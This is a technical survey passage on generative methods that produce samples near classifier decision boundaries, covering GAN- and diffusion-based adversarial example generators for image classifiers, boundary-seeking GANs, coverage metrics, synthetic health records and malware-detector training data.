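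These metrics have faults even in their intended use. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) point out in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* that coverage can be high when the densities differ widely, because one generated sample is enough to cover a ball. Their replacement counts up to $K$ generated samples per ball, and they calibrate the score to fall in proportion to the share of bad samples. In *All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*, Räisä and colleagues (2025) tested the metrics then available with simple sanity checks, and every metric failed many of them.

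A more basic obstacle for decision boundaries is that all these metrics, including the clipped versions, need a reference sample from the target distribution. Testing for evenness would therefore require an even sample of the boundary, which is what the generator is supposed to provide.

Coverage measured against a substitute reference, such as the training images, shows where the examples lie relative to that reference but not whether they leave gaps along the boundary. Venkatesh and Steinbach (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Batches*, used training images as the reference to detect attacks. On MNIST, clean test digits had a coverage of 0.39, and digits altered by FGSM reached 0.46 at one attack strength before falling at higher ones. They also tried an attack that moves along the decision boundary, which lowered coverage from 0.14 to 0.004 on MNIST and raised it from 0.49 to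 0.65 on images of tissue.

Comparing a sampler with itself does not show that it covers the whole boundary either. The expected coverage of 0.97 holds for any continuous distribution, so a generator confined to 1% of the boundary would have the same expected coverage when half of its output is the reference for the other half.

On a toy problem with a known boundary, one can compute $C_\delta$ directly. For an image classifier, the most useful check is probably a second search by an unrelated method. If it finds a boundary point farther than $\delta$ from every existing sample, the samples are not a $\delta$-cover. If it finds none, the samples may still not be a $\delta$-cover, because both methods may miss the same parts of the boundary.

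## Generators trained to fool a classifier

Most generators that attack classifiers are trained to cause wrong answers, not to produce inputs near the decision boundary. An input far past the boundary meets that goal as well as one just past it. The outputs still have to cross the boundary, so how well they cover it depends on where they cross and how far past it they go.

### Searching a GAN for misclassified images

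Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the usual rule that an adversarial example must be a small change to an existing image. An unrestricted adversarial example, in their definition, is any realistic image that the target classifier labels differently from a person. To make one, they first train an auxiliary classifier GAN. They then choose a class $y_s$ that the image should show and a wrong class $y_t$ that the target classifier should predict, and search for a latent vector $z$ that gives a low value of

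$$-\log f_{y_t}(x) + \lambda_1\, r(z) - \lambda_2 \log c_{y_s}(x), \qquad x = g(z, y_s).$$

Here $g$ is the generator, $f$ the target classifier and $c$ the GAN's own classifier. The first term falls as $f$ becomes more confident in the wrong class. In the middle term, $r(z)$ averages the amount by which each coordinate's distance from the corresponding coordinate of a random starting vector $z^0$ exceeds $\epsilon$, counting smaller distances as zero. The last term keeps $c$ confident that the image still shows $y_s$.

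The middle term produces the variety. Song and colleagues warn that without it, the search might always converge to the same example for each class. The term keeps outputs near random starting points, so they retain much of the spread of the GAN's ordinary images. Some of that spread is lost because the search runs for a fixed number of steps (100 to 500). If the target classifier does not predict $y_t$ by then, the method discards the attempt and starts again from a new random vector. Parts of the boundary that are hard to reach from typical images therefore get fewer samples.

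A low loss does not guarantee that a person would still see class $y_s$. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that an image may look unrealistic even when the GAN's own classifier labels it correctly, and Song and colleagues set the weight of that classifier's loss term to zero in their MNIST experiments. They therefore paid five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to label each image. Workers could answer that an image belonged to no class, and the majority vote decided the label. On ordinary MNIST digits, these votes matched the true label 99.6% of the time.

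The search keeps only images that fool the target classifier, so the success rate is the share of these images that workers assign to the intended class. The table compares this rate with those of attacks that make small perturbations. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and CelebA contains faces that the classifier sorts into male and female. A certified network has a proven limit on how often small perturbations can fool it.

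| Target classifier | Small perturbations | Latent search |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN, adversarially trained | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA, adversarially trained | 20.5% | 91.1% |
| MNIST, first certified network | at most 35.0% | 86.6% |
| MNIST, second certified network | at most 5.8% | 88.8% |

The latent search does not contradict the certificates, which do not cover images made from scratch. The rates also differ between classes, which the overall figures do not show. Against the first certified network, 96.8% of the images intended as eights passed the human check, but only 48.3% of those intended as ones did.

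A high success rate does not measure variety, since copies of a single convincing image would score 100%. The images are also specific to the classifier they were made for. Song and colleagues took the images that fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network and passed the human check, and tested them on a network of the same design with ordinary training. It labelled 95.1% of them correctly, so most of these images cross the first network's decision boundary but not the second's. The images may not be good training data either, as *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that training on them lowers a classifier's accuracy on clean images.

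### Why the samples overshoot

With two classes, let $u$ be the logit of the wrong class minus the logit of the right one. The misclassification loss $-\log f_{y_t}$ is then $\log(1 + e^{-u})$, and its slope is $-1/(1+e^u)$. At the decision boundary, where $u = 0$, the loss is about 0.69 and the slope is $-\tfrac12$, half its maximum steepness. Gradient descent therefore continues past the boundary, and the loss keeps falling however far the sample moves.

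In the example of two Gaussian clouds, suppose gradient descent moves a point from $(1, 0.5)$, with a step size of 0.1, to make the classifier choose the left-hand class. The point crosses the boundary on the third step. After 100 steps it is about 1.25 past the boundary, where the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 99%. The Carlini–Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ would have stopped at the boundary, where the two classes tie.

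A generator that must also resemble real data overshoots too, if the weight on fooling is large. Take the objective $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[g(x)^2]$, whose best output gathers on the boundary as $\beta$ grows, and replace the squared gap $g^2$ with $-\log f_{y_t}$. The same algebra gives a best output proportional to $p\, f_{y_t}^{\beta}$. If $p$ is the right-hand cloud and the left-hand class is the target, the density of this output along the horizontal axis peaks where

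$$2 - x_1 = 4\beta\,\sigma(4x_1).$$

For $\beta = 1$ the peak is exactly on the boundary. It is 0.66 past the boundary for $\beta = 10$ and 1.2 past it for $\beta = 100$. A stronger push towards misclassification thus moves samples across the boundary and then away from it. The samples' heights are distributed as in the data, so the samples still cluster around the middle of the boundary.

The middle term of the latent search's loss discourages large moves from the starting vector, which only partly limits how far an image goes past the boundary. An image that starts close to the boundary can still end well beyond it.

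### The easiest crossing and NAG's diversity loss

A misclassification loss also favours some parts of the boundary over others. In the earlier example of a boundary made of two segments, the logit gap has gradient 10 across one and gradient 1 across the other. A sample 0.5 past the steep segment has a loss of about 0.007, while a sample 0.5 past the shallow one has a loss of about 0.47. If both segments are equally far away, the generator gets a lower loss by crossing the steep one. Sampling within a band of scores has the opposite bias and puts too few samples on steep segments.

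An average misclassification loss is lowest when every latent vector produces the single most effective output, so mode collapse is the best solution unless something else in the training prevents it. This makes the loss worse for a generator than a closeness penalty, which gives the generator no reason to gather its samples in one place.

*NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2018) trains a generator to produce universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that each make a classifier mislabel most images when added to them. Earlier methods found one pattern at a time, and repeated runs gave very similar patterns. Mopuri and colleagues wanted a generator that would cover the whole range of patterns, so they added a term to its training loss to discourage similar outputs. The generator turns ten random numbers into a pattern $\delta$ that changes no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0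 to 255. The target classifier, with its weights frozen, takes the place of the discriminator.

The fooling loss is

$$L_f = -\log(1 - q'_c),$$

where $c$ is the class that the classifier predicts for the clean image and $q'_c$ is the probability it gives that class after the perturbation. With two classes this is the same misclassification loss as before. The diversity loss takes a batch of $B$ images $x_n$ and adds two different generated patterns to each:

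$$L_d = -\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f(x_n + \delta_n),\, f(x_n + \delta_{n'})\big).$$

Here $f$ gives the classifier's list of probabilities and $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 when no class has a nonzero probability in both. The two losses have equal weight, so training rewards the generator when different patterns send the same image to different classes.

The diversity loss counters the pull towards one easy crossing, but it doesn't reduce overshoot and may increase it. Suppose an image belongs to class A, and two patterns bring it to a tie with B and a tie with C. The probabilities for A, B and C are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ and $(\tfrac12, 0, \tfrac12)$, and their cosine distance is 0.5. If the patterns push the image on until the classifier is certain of B and certain of C, the distance rises to 1. The loss also doesn't measure variety within a single boundary.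 Two patterns that carry the image into class B at widely separated places have a distance of zero if they produce the same probabilities.

Mopuri and colleagues trained a generator for each of seven image classifiers, using 10,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On 50,000 test images, the generated patterns changed an average of 77.6% to 96.4% of predictions, depending on the classifier. An earlier method for universal perturbations did better on one of the six classifiers for which both had results.

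To measure diversity, Mopuri and colleagues added ten generated patterns to the test images and counted the labels that one of the networks predicted. The 257 most common categories accounted for 95% of the predictions, compared with 173 for the earlier method. This is an improvement, but the predictions are still heavily concentrated, given that the test images came from 1,000 categories. The count shows which classes the images end up in but not where they crossed the boundary, so the images that became "otter" could all have crossed at nearly the same place or at thousands of different ones.

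### Distances to the boundary in many directions

Neither generator came with a measurement of how far its outputs lie from the boundary. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured this distance for attacks that alter existing images. From each image, they moved in many random orthogonal directions, checking the classifier's prediction at regular steps until it changed. They recorded the distance and the new class.

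The CIFAR-10 experiments used 1,000 directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions and checked every 2 units on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The MNIST experiments used 784 directions, as many as there are pixels, and followed each both ways, for a total of 1,568. They checked every 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1. All distances were root-mean-square changes per pixel. The analysis summarised each image by its smallest and median distances.

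They compared ordinary images with the output of three attacks: FGSM, the Carlini–Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$, and their own attack, OptMargin. OptMargin looks for an example some distance from the decision boundary by requiring a small change to fool the classifier at 20 points at once: the altered image and 19 copies of it shifted in random directions.

The Carlini–Wagner examples were very close to the boundary, and in most directions the class on the other side was the original one. FGSM and OptMargin examples were farther from the boundary. Ordinary images were generally the farthest, though on MNIST no single distance cut-off cleanly separated them from OptMargin examples. Results from a defence called region classification, which takes a vote among 100 random points near the input, were consistent with these distances. On networks without adversarial training, the vote restored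 the correct label as follows.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, $\kappa = 0$ | 95% | 71% |
| FGSM | 16% | 16% |
| OptMargin | 1% | 5% |

These distances are much longer than the distance to the nearest boundary point. If the boundary were flat and a distance $h$ away from an MNIST digit, the median distance to it along random directions leading towards it would be about $40h$, because a random direction in 784 dimensions is nearly parallel to the boundary. The measurements therefore describe how much room an example has around it, and are a poor estimate of that shortest distance. Adversarial training with PGD also changed them, moving the measured boundaries closer to ordinary images on MNIST and farther from them on CIFAR-10.

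He and colleagues then trained a small network to tell adversarial from ordinary images, using only the sorted distances and the neighbouring classes. It distinguished OptMargin examples from ordinary MNIST images with 90.4% accuracy, so an adversarial example can have a margin around it and still be in an unusual place relative to the boundary. When trained on Carlini–Wagner examples instead, the small network missed 74.1% of the OptMargin examples for the ordinarily trained MNIST classifier, which shows that two attacks can place their outputs very differently around the same classifier.

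The method searches outwards from one image at a time, so it gives little information about how a set of images is spread along the boundary. It is also slow, taking around 70 seconds per image in the slowest case, though examples near the boundary took much less.

### A generator aimed at every class boundary

Moraffah and Liu (2024), in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, aim to generate samples on or close to the target classifier's boundaries for all classes. Their attacker can see the target's outputs but not its gradients, so they train a substitute network $S$ to imitate those outputs and compute the generator's losses from $S$. A discriminator, trained partly on adversarial examples, keeps the images realistic.

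The term meant to bring samples to the boundary is the inter-class similarity loss. For an image $x$ that should show class $y$, it is

$$L_{\text{sim}} = \max_{j \neq y} \log S_j(x) - \log S_y(x).$$

This quantity is zero when $S$ gives class $y$ the same score as the highest-scoring other class, and negative when $S$ scores $y$ higher. The paper describes both maximising and minimising it, but only increasing it moves an image of class $y$ towards the boundary.

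Raising it without limit would carry the image across. A second loss, $-\log S_y(x)$, pulls the other way by asking $S$ to keep recognising class $y$. Moraffah and Liu give both terms a weight of 1. Subtracting $L_{\text{sim}}$ from the second loss then cancels $\log S_y$ and leaves

$$-\max_{j \neq y} \log S_j(x),$$

which is the misclassification loss that Song and colleagues use when any wrong class will do. On this reading the generator would overshoot as well, apart from what the discriminator prevents. The Carlini–Wagner loss, from which Moraffah and Liu adapted theirs, includes a floor that ends the push at a tie. With that floor, the two terms add up to $-\log \min(S_y, \max_{j \neq y} S_j)$. This is lowest where both probabilities are ½, exactly on the boundary. Whether the generator seeks the boundary thus turns on a detail that the published formula leaves out.

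Even then, the boundary is that of the substitute $S$, not the target. *What Should They Look Like?*, a companion manuscript by Moraffah, Xiao and Liu, reports that the substitutes in three earlier attacks agreed with their targets less than 20% of the time, despite accuracies of 60% to over 90%. These figures are so far apart that they were almost certainly measured on different inputs. Where a substitute and its target disagree, a sample on the substitute's boundary may be far from the target's.

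The diversity loss is the closest any of these methods comes to rewarding even coverage. For each class $y$, it averages the probabilities of the other classes over a batch of images and rewards high entropy, which is greatest when the average is spread equally among those classes. Moraffah and colleagues reason that samples scattered evenly across the boundaries would have evenly distributed runner-up classes, but such a distribution doesn't imply even coverage. With ten classes, a generator that could produce only nine different images per class, one on the boundary with each other class, would have a perfectly even distribution of runners-up. The loss can ensure that every pair of classes appears, but it doesn't affect how samples are spread along the boundary between them. It would also give a large boundary and a small one the same number of samples.

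Moraffah and Liu measured how often their attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it fooled the target classifiers more often than six earlier attacks that also relied on substitutes. Adding the similarity loss raised success rates, and adding the diversity loss raised them further. The similarity loss made a much larger difference when any wrong class would do, while the diversity loss mattered relatively more when the attacker had to reach a chosen class. One would expect this pattern if the generator reached more pairs of classes. The companion manuscript adds two-dimensional pictures in which the samples look more scattered, and plots in which many adversarial examples and some ordinary images lie near the boundary.

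None of these works measured coverage of the boundary. Song and colleagues counted images that passed a human check, Mopuri and colleagues counted labels, He and colleagues measured the surroundings of individual images, and Moraffah and colleagues counted successful attacks.

### Diffusion-based attacks

Newer attacks use diffusion models, which let an attacker intervene at many denoising steps. *ScoreAdv* (2025) moves the sample slightly after each step, along the gradient that pushes the target classifier towards a chosen wrong label.

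Another attack, AdvPP, treats the task as sampling from a density with two factors. One is an exponential of the classifier's loss, and the other keeps the sample close in meaning to an original image. This density has the same form as $p\, f_{y_t}^{\beta}$, so weighting the classifier heavily should push AdvPP's samples past the boundary too.

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful independent figures on diversity. They ran three diffusion-based attacks and three colour-changing attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photographs and an adversarially trained classifier, then computed recall and coverage against the real photographs. People also rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real), and unmodified photographs averaged between 0.59 and 1.03. The table includes one of the colour attacks, Natural Color Fool, for comparison.

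| Attack | Success rate | Recall | Coverage | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 0.741 | 0.991 | −1.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.813 | 0.983 | −0.52 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.671 | 0.965 | −1.16 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | 0.996 | 0.998 | −1.69 |

Coverage is close to 1 in every row, but it measures how well the outputs cover the photographs, not the decision boundary. All four attacks start from existing photographs, so their outputs can be varied without any effort to spread along the boundary. The colour attack had the best recall and coverage of all six attacks but the worst human rating, so a set of images can score high on these metrics even when people easily recognise the images as altered. Fazlija and colleagues found that none of the six attacks produced images that people rated about as real as unmodified ones.

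Other recent attacks report FID instead. *NatADiff* (2025) steers images using both a true class and an adversarial one, and includes a step called adversarial boundary guidance. It reports FID against ordinary ImageNet photographs and against ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. ImageNet-A is the more relevant reference, but it is not a sample of the target classifier's boundary. *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* (2025) modifies the image generator Stable Diffusion so that a classifier mislabels the images it generates. It reports classifier accuracy, distance from the unaltered model's images, and FID.

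Steering with a classifier need not reduce variety. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) tests whether steered samples gather on a few easily classified images. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate of three steering methods also had the highest recall, 22% above that of a gradient-based method. However, that experiment steered images towards their correct class, which favours images deep inside a class over those near its edge.

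## The boundary-seeking GAN and the boundary it seeks

A generator trained to fool a classifier overshoots the decision boundary because its loss keeps falling on the far side. *Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hjelm, Jacob and colleagues, 2017) introduced a loss that is lowest exactly on the decision boundary of the GAN's discriminator, which separates real data from generated data. The training involves no target classifier and aims to reproduce the data distribution, so the method does not itself correct the overshoot.

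### The problem of discrete data

Hjelm and colleagues were trying to make GANs work on discrete data, such as text or images whose pixels are either black or white. An ordinary GAN trains its generator by backpropagation, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the output and, in turn, the discriminator's score. This requires the output to vary smoothly with the parameters. Suppose the generator computes a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and rounds it to black or white. Raising the number from 0.30 to 0.31 still gives black, so the derivative is zero and the generator gets no training signal. Microsoft Research's post on the method, *Boundary-seeking GANs*, mentions translation, image captions and genetics as areas with the same difficulty.

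One existing workaround, Gumbel-Softmax, replaces the hard choice with a smooth approximation during training. Hjelm and colleagues tried it on black-and-white MNIST digits with three optimisers, four learning rates and nine schedules for sharpening the approximation. Training diverged throughout, and no setting gave satisfactory digits.

### Reweighting the generator's samples

Their own method uses the discriminator's score as a weight instead of differentiating through the output. Let $F(x) = \log \frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)}$ be the discriminator's logit, which is positive for inputs that it scores as more likely real than generated. Rearranging the earlier formula for the best discriminator, $D = p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}} + p_g)$, gives

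$$p_{\text{data}}(x) = p_g(x)\, w(x), \qquad w(x) = e^{F(x)} = \frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)}.$$

The importance weight $w(x)$ is how many times more common $x$ is in the data than in the generator's output. A perfect discriminator would therefore be enough to recover the data distribution from an imperfect generator. For example, suppose the only possible outputs are A and B, which are equally common in the data, but the generator produces A 80% of the time.

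| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the data | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the generator's output | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Best discriminator's score $D$ | 0.385 | 0.714 |
| Weight $w = D/(1-D)$ | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Generator's share × weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A real discriminator is never perfect, so the reweighted shares may not add up to 1. Hjelm and colleagues divide by their total $Z$ to estimate the data distribution, $\tilde p(x) = p_g(x)\, w(x) / Z$. If a half-trained discriminator scored A at 0.45 and B at 0.6, the weights would be 0.82 and 1.5, and the estimate would be about 0.69 for A and 0.31 for B. This estimate is still wrong, but it is closer to the data distribution than the generator's distribution is. They argue that a good discriminator is easier to train than a good generator, because the generator's objective shifts whenever the discriminator changes.

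*Boundary-Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks* credits Che and colleagues with finding the same distribution independently, in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017). Their method, MaliGAN, applies the weights to a delayed copy of the generator, which it updates less often to keep training stable.

The weights can't restore an output the generator has stopped producing. If the generator returns only A, there is no sample of B to weight heavily. The method can correct the frequencies of outputs the generator already produces, but it relies on the generator's remaining randomness to find new ones.

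### The policy-gradient update

To use the weights, the generator has to supply probabilities instead of a finished output. For each latent vector $z$ it returns a distribution $g(x \mid z)$, for instance the chance that each pixel is white. One update then goes as follows:

1. Draw $N$ latent vectors, and draw $M$ outputs from $g(x \mid z)$ for each of them. Hjelm and colleagues used $M = 20$.
2. Compute the discriminator's score for every output and turn it into a weight $w = D/(1-D)$.
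3. Divide each weight by the sum of the weights for the same latent vector. Call the result $\tilde w$.
4. Change the generator's parameters $\psi$ so that outputs with large weights become more probable:

$$\Delta\psi \propto \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \tilde w^{(n,m)}\, \nabla_\psi \log g(x^{(n,m)} \mid z^{(n)}).$$

This is a policy gradient, a reinforcement learning technique that makes rewarded choices more likely. It differentiates the probability of an output, not the output itself, so rounding no longer matters.

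In the example with two outputs, let a single parameter $\theta$ set the probability of B to $\sigma(\theta) = 0.2$, whatever the latent vector. The gradient of $\log g$ is $0.8$ for a sample of B and $-0.2$ for a sample of A. Ten samples typically contain eight of A and two of B. After normalisation, each A has a weight of 0.0625 and each B has a weight of 0.25, so each output has a total weight of 0.5. The update is proportional to $0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.3$, which makes B more likely. Once the generator produces both outputs equally often, the two terms cancel on average and the average update is zero.

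The third step normalises the weights separately for each latent vector, because estimating one overall constant $Z$ makes the updates noisy. In tests on MNIST with 5, 10 and 100 outputs per latent vector, separate normalisation clearly gave better generators. Hjelm and colleagues prove that if the generator matches the reweighted distribution for every latent vector, it matches the reweighted distribution overall.

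That proof holds only if every latent vector has some chance of producing every output. Suppose eight out of ten equally likely latent vectors always give A and the other two always give B. All the outputs from any one latent vector then have the same weight, so normalising removes the difference between 0.625 and 2.5. The update is therefore zero, and the generator stays at 80% A. A real network never gives a probability of exactly zero, but it can come close. If each of the eight latent vectors has a 0.001 chance of giving B, only about one in 50 sets of 20 outputs from one of those vectors contains a B. The method therefore evens out frequencies quickly only while individual latent vectors still produce varied outputs.

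### The loss for continuous data

For ordinary images, where gradients do reach the generator, Hjelm and colleagues use a simpler loss. A generator that matches the data has $w = 1$ everywhere, so $F = 0$, and the loss penalises any departure from that value:

$$L(z) = F(G(z))^2 = \big(\log D(G(z)) - \log(1 - D(G(z)))\big)^2.$$

The loss is zero where $D = \tfrac12$, on the discriminator's decision boundary. The usual alternative, maximising $\log D(G(z))$, has no such stopping point. In its post, Microsoft Research describes the usual loss as concave and the new one as convex, and says the concave loss depends on constant retraining of the discriminator to keep learning stable.

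Hjelm and colleagues illustrate the difference with a one-dimensional example. Real samples are centred at 2, generated samples at $-2$, and the discriminator is $D(x) = \sigma(0.8x)$. Maximising $\log D$ moves the generated samples to the right without limit, past the real ones, whereas the squared loss stops them at 0.

With this discriminator, the squared loss is 2.56 at the centre of the real data, so a generator trained against it would settle at 0, halfway to the data, where real samples are very rare. The generator reaches the data only because training keeps updating the discriminator. Suppose the real and generated samples have the same spread and the generator can only shift its samples. Once the generated samples are centred at 0, the best new discriminator has its boundary at 1. After the generated samples shift to 1, the next boundary is at 1.5, and each further round halves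 the remaining distance to the data.

The same retraining keeps the samples varied. A generator free to change its spread could lower its loss in the first round by putting every sample exactly at 0. The next discriminator would then learn to classify samples at 0 as generated, and the loss there would rise. In the ideal end state, the generator matches the data and $D$ is ½ everywhere, so every input is on the discriminator's boundary and the boundary no longer separates real samples from generated ones.

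### Why it does not find a target classifier's boundary

A target classifier that separates threes from sevens has a boundary between the two digits. A boundary-seeking GAN trained successfully on the same digits mostly produces clear threes and sevens, because most of the data are clear. In the earlier example of two Gaussian clouds, its samples would be distributed like the clouds, so very few would fall near the classifier's boundary. To cover that boundary evenly, the GAN would have to be trained on an even sample of boundary points, and nobody has such a sample.

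Another idea is to keep the squared loss but replace $F$ with the target classifier's score gap $g$. In the two-cloud example $g = 4x_1$, so the loss is $16x_1^2$. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.025 moves a sample from $(1, 0.5)$ to $(0.2, 0.5)$, then $(0.04, 0.5)$, then $(0.008, 0.5)$. The samples approach the target classifier's boundary, but their heights never change. If the generator starts with heights between 0 and 1, its samples end up only on that stretch of the boundary.

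The swap removes the retraining. When generated samples crowd together, a retrained discriminator learns to give them a negative $F$, and the loss then pushes them towards places with fewer generated samples. The target classifier is fixed, so nothing pushes crowded samples apart and, as noted earlier, even complete collapse does not increase the loss.

The importance weights work even less well with a fixed classifier, because they don't lead the generator to the classifier's boundary. Suppose the generator produces three outputs equally often, with score gaps of $-1$, 0 and 1. After three rounds of reweighting by $e^g$, 95% of the probability is on the output with a gap of 1 and less than 5% is on the boundary. This doesn't happen with a discriminator, because its score for an output falls as that output becomes more common.

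One could train the generator against both networks, using the discriminator for realism and the target classifier's gap for closeness to the boundary. The best possible result is then the compromise derived earlier, which spreads examples unevenly along the boundary.

### Experiments on images

The first test in the later version of the paper checks whether the update can train a network. The generator is an ordinary image classifier that labels CIFAR-10 photographs, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish true pairs of image and label from generated ones. The versions with importance weights had test errors of 26.0% to 28.1%, depending on which measure of difference between distributions they minimised, compared with 26.6% for ordinary supervised training of the same network. A Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), which replaces the discriminator's probability with an estimate of the distance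 between real and generated data, had an error of 72.3% when its weights were clipped to a small range. So the update gives a usable training signal for discrete outputs. The experiment doesn't test variety, because each photograph has one correct label, which a good generator should return every time.

Hjelm and colleagues trained generators on discrete images, using black-and-white MNIST digits and CelebA faces reduced to 16 colours. They describe both sets of output as highly varied, but they judged this by eye and hand-picked one of the two displays of digits to show the diversity. With continuous images of faces and house numbers, they found the samples "no better nor worse" than those of a normal GAN, according to the first version of the paper.

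The appendix compares the boundary-seeking GAN more quantitatively with WGAN-GP, a Wasserstein GAN that penalises steep gradients instead of clipping weights, on discrete MNIST. WGAN-GP avoids the discrete step of drawing black or white pixels by passing the generator's probabilities straight to the discriminator. After training, Hjelm and colleagues froze each generator and trained new, larger discriminators to estimate how far 60,000 generated digits were from the 60,000 training digits. They used the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, the reverse KL divergence and the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other.

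| Generator | JS | Reverse KL | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary-seeking, trained on JS | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Boundary-seeking, trained on reverse KL | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| WGAN-GP, drawn pixels | 0.45 | 1.32 | 0.87 |
| WGAN-GP, raw probabilities | – | – | 0.54 |

The boundary-seeking generators were closer to the data on all three measures, although the JS difference between the second and third rows is well within the error. Oddly, the generator trained on reverse KL did worse on reverse KL than the one trained on JS. The measures compare whole distributions of digits, so a generator that left out some kinds of digit should generally score worse. But blurred or malformed digits would also worsen the scores, and the table doesn't distinguish between the two faults.

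Hjelm and colleagues also report that people could not see a difference in quality between these models' samples, even though one generator's reverse KL divergence was eight times another's. This is a good reason to distrust a page of varied-looking samples as evidence of even coverage.

The stability test updated the generator five times for every discriminator update, whereas the usual practice is to train the discriminator at least as often as the generator. This gave the generator more time to exploit an outdated score. After 50 passes through the data for the discriminator and 250 for the generator, the two standard GAN losses gave quite poor samples and the boundary-seeking loss gave noticeably better ones. By 100 passes, the standard losses had improved but still gave much worse samples than the boundary-seeking loss.

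In a related test, Hjelm and colleagues took an already trained GAN and gave its discriminator another 1,000 updates. Instead of training the generator further, they then changed the pixels of generated images directly by gradient descent on each loss. The boundary-seeking loss degraded the images least. Both results fit the idea that a loss with a stopping point does less damage when the discriminator is out of date. However, they concern only image quality. Hjelm and colleagues did not count how many kinds of image each generator produced or measure how close any output was to the boundary of a separate classifier.

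The stability also has limits. In the MNIST experiments on normalising the weights, Hjelm and colleagues added a penalty on the discriminator's gradient because some penalty was needed to keep nearly all the models stable.

### Measured variety in health records

Better evidence on variety comes from medicine. In *Synthesizing electronic health records using improved generative adversarial networks*, Baowaly, Lin and colleagues (2018) generated artificial patient records that list how often each diagnosis or procedure code appeared. They modified medGAN, in which a decoder turns the generator's continuous output into a record, by replacing its loss with either a Wasserstein loss (medWGAN) or a boundary-seeking loss (medBGAN).

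The codes form a fixed list, so those that never appear in a synthetic data set are easy to count. MIMIC-III contains records from a hospital's critical care units, and the extended version adds procedure codes.

| Data set | Codes | Missing from real data | medGAN | medWGAN | medBGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 942 | 6 | 324 | 607 | 163 |
| MIMIC-III, extended | 1,651 | 26 | 620 | 1,135 | 453 |
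| Taiwan insurance records | 1,015 | 5 | 172 | 694 | 128 |

The boundary-seeking version missed the fewest codes every time, but its synthetic set, which was about as large as the training data, still lacked about a sixth of the MIMIC-III codes. Rare conditions are hard to learn because they have few examples, and 90% of the MIMIC-III codes each apply to fewer than 3% of patients.

Baowaly and colleagues also looked for rules such as "patients with this code usually have that one too". Real MIMIC-III data gave 72 such rules. medBGAN's records reproduced 67 of them, but more than half of the 153 rules in those records were spurious. medWGAN's records reproduced only 52 but had 12 spurious ones. On the Taiwanese data, medBGAN recovered 60 of 63 real rules along with 460 false ones. Its records included nearly all the common combinations of codes but made many others too common. Similarly, a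 sampler can reach most of a decision boundary and still get the density along it badly wrong.

The loss may not be the only reason for the wider range of codes. Baowaly and colleagues tuned the number of discriminator updates per generator update and chose five for medBGAN and two for the other models. More discriminator training, the opposite of the conditions in the stability test, should make the importance of each generated sample easier to judge.

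An independent comparison by Yan, Yan and colleagues (2022), *A Multifaceted benchmarking of synthetic electronic health record generation models*, was less favourable to medBGAN. They tested five GANs on records from two American medical centres, along with a baseline that drew each feature separately from its real frequencies. They describe medBGAN as aiming for points near the discriminator's boundary. It matched the real frequencies less well than EMR-WGAN, a newer Wasserstein model, and ranked between second and fifth out of six for three uses of the data at each centre. The boundary-seeking loss evidently does not make training stable in every setting, since medBGAN's training loss fluctuated and then grew very large, as medGAN's did, so Yan and colleagues stopped training just before the rise.

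The baseline matched individual frequencies better than any other model, but it ignored every relationship between features. A model can therefore reproduce how often each code appears, or generate an even count of class labels, and still match the full distribution poorly.

### Malware and the detector's boundary

The word "boundary" is especially easy to misread in computer security, because a malware detector has its own boundary between harmful and harmless programs. *Generative adversarial network to detect unseen Internet of Things malware* describes MalGan, a system for networks of connected devices, where few malware samples are available for training. A boundary-seeking GAN generates new malware samples from raw byte code. A detector combining a convolutional network, a recurrent network and an attention mechanism then learns to recognise malware it has not seen before. The system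 had a higher detection rate than earlier algorithms on standard collections of Windows and device malware.

The boundary-seeking GAN is a sensible choice because bytes are discrete. But the goal is more training data that resembles known malware, and the method is not described as producing samples near the detector's boundary. If the GAN trains only on malware, the boundary its discriminator learns can't be the one between harmful and harmless programs. *Malware Traffic Identification in Internet of Things* uses a boundary-based GAN in much the same way. The paper distinguishes between using GANs to imitate data, which can improve a detector, and using them to make adversarial examples that test or defeat one.

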